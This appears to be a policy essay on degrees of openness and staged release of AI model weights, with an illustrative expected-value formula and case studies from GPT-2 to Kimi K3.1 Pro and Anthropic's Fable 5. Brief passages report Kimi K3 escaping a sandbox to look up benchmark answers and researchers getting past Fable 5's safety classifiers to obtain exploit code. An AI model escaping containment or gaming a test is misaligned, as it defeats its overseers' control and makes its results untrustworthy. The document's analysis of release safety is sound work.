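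Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite Solaiman's gradient in support of their view that openness comes in degrees. They object to judging a system by one feature, such as access or licensing, because companies can then call a model open source when they have released only its weights. Solaiman had already conceded that the gradient does not capture every component. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), based on a meeting of more than 40 researchers and practitioners, takes a similar approach. It divides a system into data, code, weights, the product built on the model, and the hardware and software it runs on. A developer can open each of these to a different degree.

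Component scores are a good guide to how transparent a release is, but a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse count all 14 aspects equally, and only two concern model weights. A developer that published its data, code and papers but kept the weights private could outscore Meta and still be able to withdraw its model, though others might use the material to build their own. A developer that published only the weights would score low but could not take them back. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse allow for different weightings, and anyone using the scores to assess misuse would need one.

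*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) raises a different objection, that the gradient covers only decisions developers make about their own systems. It proposes instead sorting access by the user's purpose, from learning to frontier research, and putting regulators in charge of the tiers.

### Availability and access

In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues argue that releasing a component makes it available but does not ensure that people can use it. Access in this practical sense depends on resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing means the hardware and money needed to run a system. Technical usability covers interfaces, software tools and the skill they require. Utility means how well the system suits people's needs, for example by working in their language.

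The costs are clearest for Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Compressed to 8 bits per parameter, its weights take up 405 gigabytes of memory, and running them requires at least eight Nvidia H100s, specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. At about $25,000 per chip, eight cost $200,000, not including servers. Running the model at its original 16-bit precision, with room for the longest inputs it accepts, requires 12 chips, which cost $300,000. Electricity for eight chips running all year adds about $8,700 at average US prices.

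A permanently available model may therefore not be widely used. Anyone with enough storage can keep the file, but few individuals or university groups can buy the equipment to run it. Renting the equipment for short periods costs much less. Solaiman and colleagues quote a price of $8.25 per chip per hour, so eight chips cost $66 an hour, or $578,160 for a year of continuous use. Someone with a few hundred dollars could run the model for an afternoon, but a research group might be unable to afford a long project.

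Most people don't need to rent chips, because other companies host the model and charge about $5 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that a user sends. These companies can monitor their customers, even though Meta cannot. The high cost of hardware therefore mainly limits sustained private use, which is the hardest kind to monitor.

This obstacle is likely to shrink over time. Solaiman and colleagues describe ways to compress models to need less computing power, and they cite phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model that runs on a phone and performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on standard tests. As computing gets cheaper, more people will be able to run weights that a developer published years earlier. Developers that rely on high computing costs to limit misuse do not control those costs.

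A closed model can reach far more people than an open one. OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights for download, but it ran the model and provided the interface, so users needed no special hardware or technical training. Solaiman and colleagues warn that such interfaces also help malicious users with few computer skills. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum about running models locally, supports their emphasis on practical access. The forum's members judged openness less by formal definitions than by what they could realistically do with a model.

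In the 2025 paper, Solaiman and colleagues discuss staged release as a method of distribution, no longer as a level of release. They suggest that a set timetable for publishing weights can help people understand threats and trust the process.

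## Whether releasing in stages makes an irreversible step safer

Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time before each further publication, but a later stage cannot undo an earlier one. In that time, the developer may learn something that changes its decision, and other people can prepare. Economists call the first benefit option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open while better information is on its way. It is highest when only one of the choices is permanent, as when a developer chooses between waiting and publishing weights, which cannot be undone.

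Waiting also deprives people of a useful model and prevents researchers from studying it. The delay may achieve nothing if someone else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, as two students did six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

### A formula for the gain from waiting

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real release. Suppose a developer can either publish a model's weights at once or run a trial stage first and publish only if the trial reveals no serious harm. The gain from running the trial is

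G = pH[1 − (1 − s + sr)(1 − g)] − d

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is harmful | 0.1 |
| H | Size of the harm if it is | 100 |
| s | Chance that the stage reveals the harm | 0.5 |
| r | Chance that others publish an equivalent anyway | 0.2 or 0.8 |
| g | Share of the harm that preparation averts | 0 or 0.2 |
| d | Cost of the delay | 2 |

The expected harm of publishing at once is pH, which is 10 in the example. With a trial stage, a harmful model can still reach the public in two ways. The trial may fail to reveal the danger, with probability 1 − s, and the developer then publishes the model. Or the trial may reveal the danger and the developer withholds the model, but someone else publishes an equivalent, with probability sr. In both cases, preparation reduces the harm by the share g. G is pH minus the expected harm that remains and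 the loss from the delay.

| r | g | G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | +2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.8 |

If nobody prepares, the formula becomes G = pHs(1 − r) − d, and the gain in this example disappears once r reaches 0.6. If others are certain to publish an equivalent, the formula becomes G = pHg − d. The value of s then makes no difference, because the developer can't keep the capability from the public, whatever it learns. In that case, staging is worthwhile only if preparation prevents more than a fifth of the harm.

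OpenAI was close to that position in November 2019, when a comparable model was already public. Any value the last stage still had came from giving others time, for example to build detectors.

The formula leaves out false alarms. A developer may see signs of danger in a harmless model and withhold it, losing all the benefits of publishing it. That loss can be far greater than the loss from a short delay. The formula also leaves out the possibility that evidence from small models is misleading about large ones. In the GPT-2 surveys, credibility did not rise evenly with model size. A developer reassured by a weak model may greatly overestimate s.

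The formula also rests on two assumptions that did not hold for GPT-2. The first is that the trial stage is harmless, but Weiss needed only the smallest GPT-2 to flood a government website with comments. The second is that r is fixed, but OpenAI's paper and smaller models made the largest model easier to replicate.

### Hosting a model before publishing it

OpenAI released every public stage of GPT-2 as a download. A developer can instead make the first stage reversible by hosting the model and publishing the weights later, as Stability AI tried to do in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Stability AI had planned to publish them anyway, so the leak shortened the time that the hosted stage was meant to provide. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's effects on society takes at least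 several weeks, and sometimes years.

In the formula, a leak has the same effect as replication, except that the new owners get an exact copy without paying to train it. Therefore, r depends partly on the developer's security.

OpenAI relied on private testing for gpt-oss, its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates their release to August 2025. That July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release for more safety tests, explaining that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI also tested a worst case by fine-tuning the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

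This is a more relevant test for a downloadable model than checking whether the finished model refuses harmful requests, since users can train the refusals away. It can raise s without giving anyone else access to the model. But it has little effect on g, because outsiders who cannot use a model have less opportunity to prepare for it.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has hosted its recent models for a week or two before publishing their weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined the model's hacking ability and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations or trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot later published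 the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Outside testers had thus found a weakness that matters more in a downloadable model, and the release went ahead. That may not have been reckless, since The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the same model as well behind the leading American systems at hacking. But a stage can prevent harm only if some finding would make the developer stop, so s must include the developer's willingness to act on bad news.

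### Removing a capability before release

Moonshot AI launched the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its apps and API on 23 October 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. It released them on 4 November. The hosted stage lasted 12 days, as long as Stable Diffusion's had before the leak.

Moonshot took the more important precaution earlier, during training. It had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later phase that rewarded the model for succeeding at tasks. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

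Moonshot then compared versions of the model on an internal test. Each version received a program's source code, the program itself and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to make the program run the attacker's code. The software included the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, the released version solved 81%, and Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

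The cuts therefore took away 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement, or about a sixth. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to restore the skill by fine-tuning the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

Moonshot said it aimed to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and did not claim to have made the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and reported that an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%. If these figures are right, K3.1 Pro gave attackers little that they could not already get. OpenAI reasoned similarly in November 2019 about a far less dangerous skill. The argument is sound for one developer at a time, but each release also raises the level of ability that the next developer can cite as already available.

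Moonshot's comparison is still useful because few developers publish results with and without a precaution. It also shows that the hosted stage had little to do with this precaution, since Moonshot had made the cuts before the launch. The hosted stage lasted 12 days and its end date was already promised, so outsiders had little time to find a reason to stop.

Constantin reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. K3's weights were already public by then, so the discovery could inform the release of K3.1 Pro but could not affect access to K3.

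### Two models that Anthropic could switch off

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, staged a release without publishing any weights. In April 2026 it gave approved organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The Decoder reports 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

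Preparation can achieve more with Mythos Preview than it could with GPT-2. No vendor could fix machine-written text, as EFF pointed out in 2019, but a program's maintainers can repair the flaws that Mythos Preview finds. The formula's g is therefore higher, which makes a delay worthwhile even when other developers are sure to catch up. The size of the increase depends on how quickly users install the repairs.

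On 9 June, Anthropic moved to the next stage by releasing two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to vetted partners. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers most blocked requests instead, and that at least 95% of sessions in early data did not use this fallback. Anthropic divided its release by user and safeguard, whereas OpenAI had divided GPT-2's by model size.

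Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered that no foreign national could use either model without a licence, even inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

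Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Over the next two weeks it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access to both models returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

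Anthropic could withdraw its models, change their safeguards and bring them back because it had never released the weights. OpenAI could not have done this with GPT-2, whose weights are still available to download.

The episode doesn't show that the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic disputed the need for it and found in its tests that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 left the capability available in other models, because a developer can withdraw only its own models.

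Reversibility also means that users can lose a model they depend on without having done anything wrong. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order cut off allied governments from a model important to their security. The formula includes the harm of waiting for a model but not the harm of losing one, which could be larger for hospitals, banks or governments that have built the model into their work.

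### Publicity or caution

The decision to withhold Mythos Preview revived the suspicion that companies do this to make their models look powerful. The Decoder compares it with the withholding of GPT-2, which some researchers had dismissed as a publicity stunt. It quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" but expected the caution to be justified this time.

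Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, was harsher. Just Security reports that after the June order, he blamed the "ridiculous fear mongering" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for what had happened. This complaint is somewhat different because it concerns the effect of Amodei's warnings on the government, and it would apply even if Anthropic had sincerely believed them.

The best evidence against the charge of a stunt is the software flaws Anthropic documented. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also found a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, and wrote a working exploit without human help. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two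 in several hundred attempts.

These are Anthropic's own results, but a software flaw is easier to check than a forecast about fake news because the program's maintainers can reproduce it. Some maintainers had independently noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had gone from obviously wrong to worth worrying about within months. Those reports came from AI tools in general, so they support Anthropic's account of the danger more than its claim that Mythos Preview was exceptional.

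OpenAI had little comparable evidence in February 2019. Anthropic may also have benefited from the publicity, but the flaws are still real.

### How long a delay can last

The value of withholding a model depends heavily on how soon a downloadable one matches it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on a general index of AI ability.

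| Downloadable model | Weights published | Days behind at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The flagship models were roughly two to six months behind, and the lag showed no steady trend across these five. Other measurements are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag on its own index at four months since January 2026. The British institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's article on Kimi K3.

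The answer also depends on which closed model is considered equivalent to the open one. A discussion under the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* places DeepSeek's V4-Pro (April 2026) about five months behind one group of closed models and eight to nine months behind another.

Raschka's figures can understate how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones, which matters for a decision about release. They measure the gap on the day a downloadable model appears, when the gap is smallest. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed since publication and no better open model had replaced it. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, so a developer that keeps a model private or gated has a longer lead than the index shows.

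Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index, became downloadable 148 days later, on 4 November. The public could then download a model of at least similar general ability, and neither Anthropic nor anyone else could enforce a classifier on it. The partners who received Mythos Preview in April had about seven months before that date to look for flaws and repair them.

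General ability doesn't fully predict hacking ability, and the lead in hacking may last longer. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index in July, but the government testers found it well behind the leading American models at writing exploits. Moonshot's cuts should have widened the gap a little for K3.1 Pro, though Moonshot reported that it solved more than twice as many exploit tasks as K3 had three months earlier.
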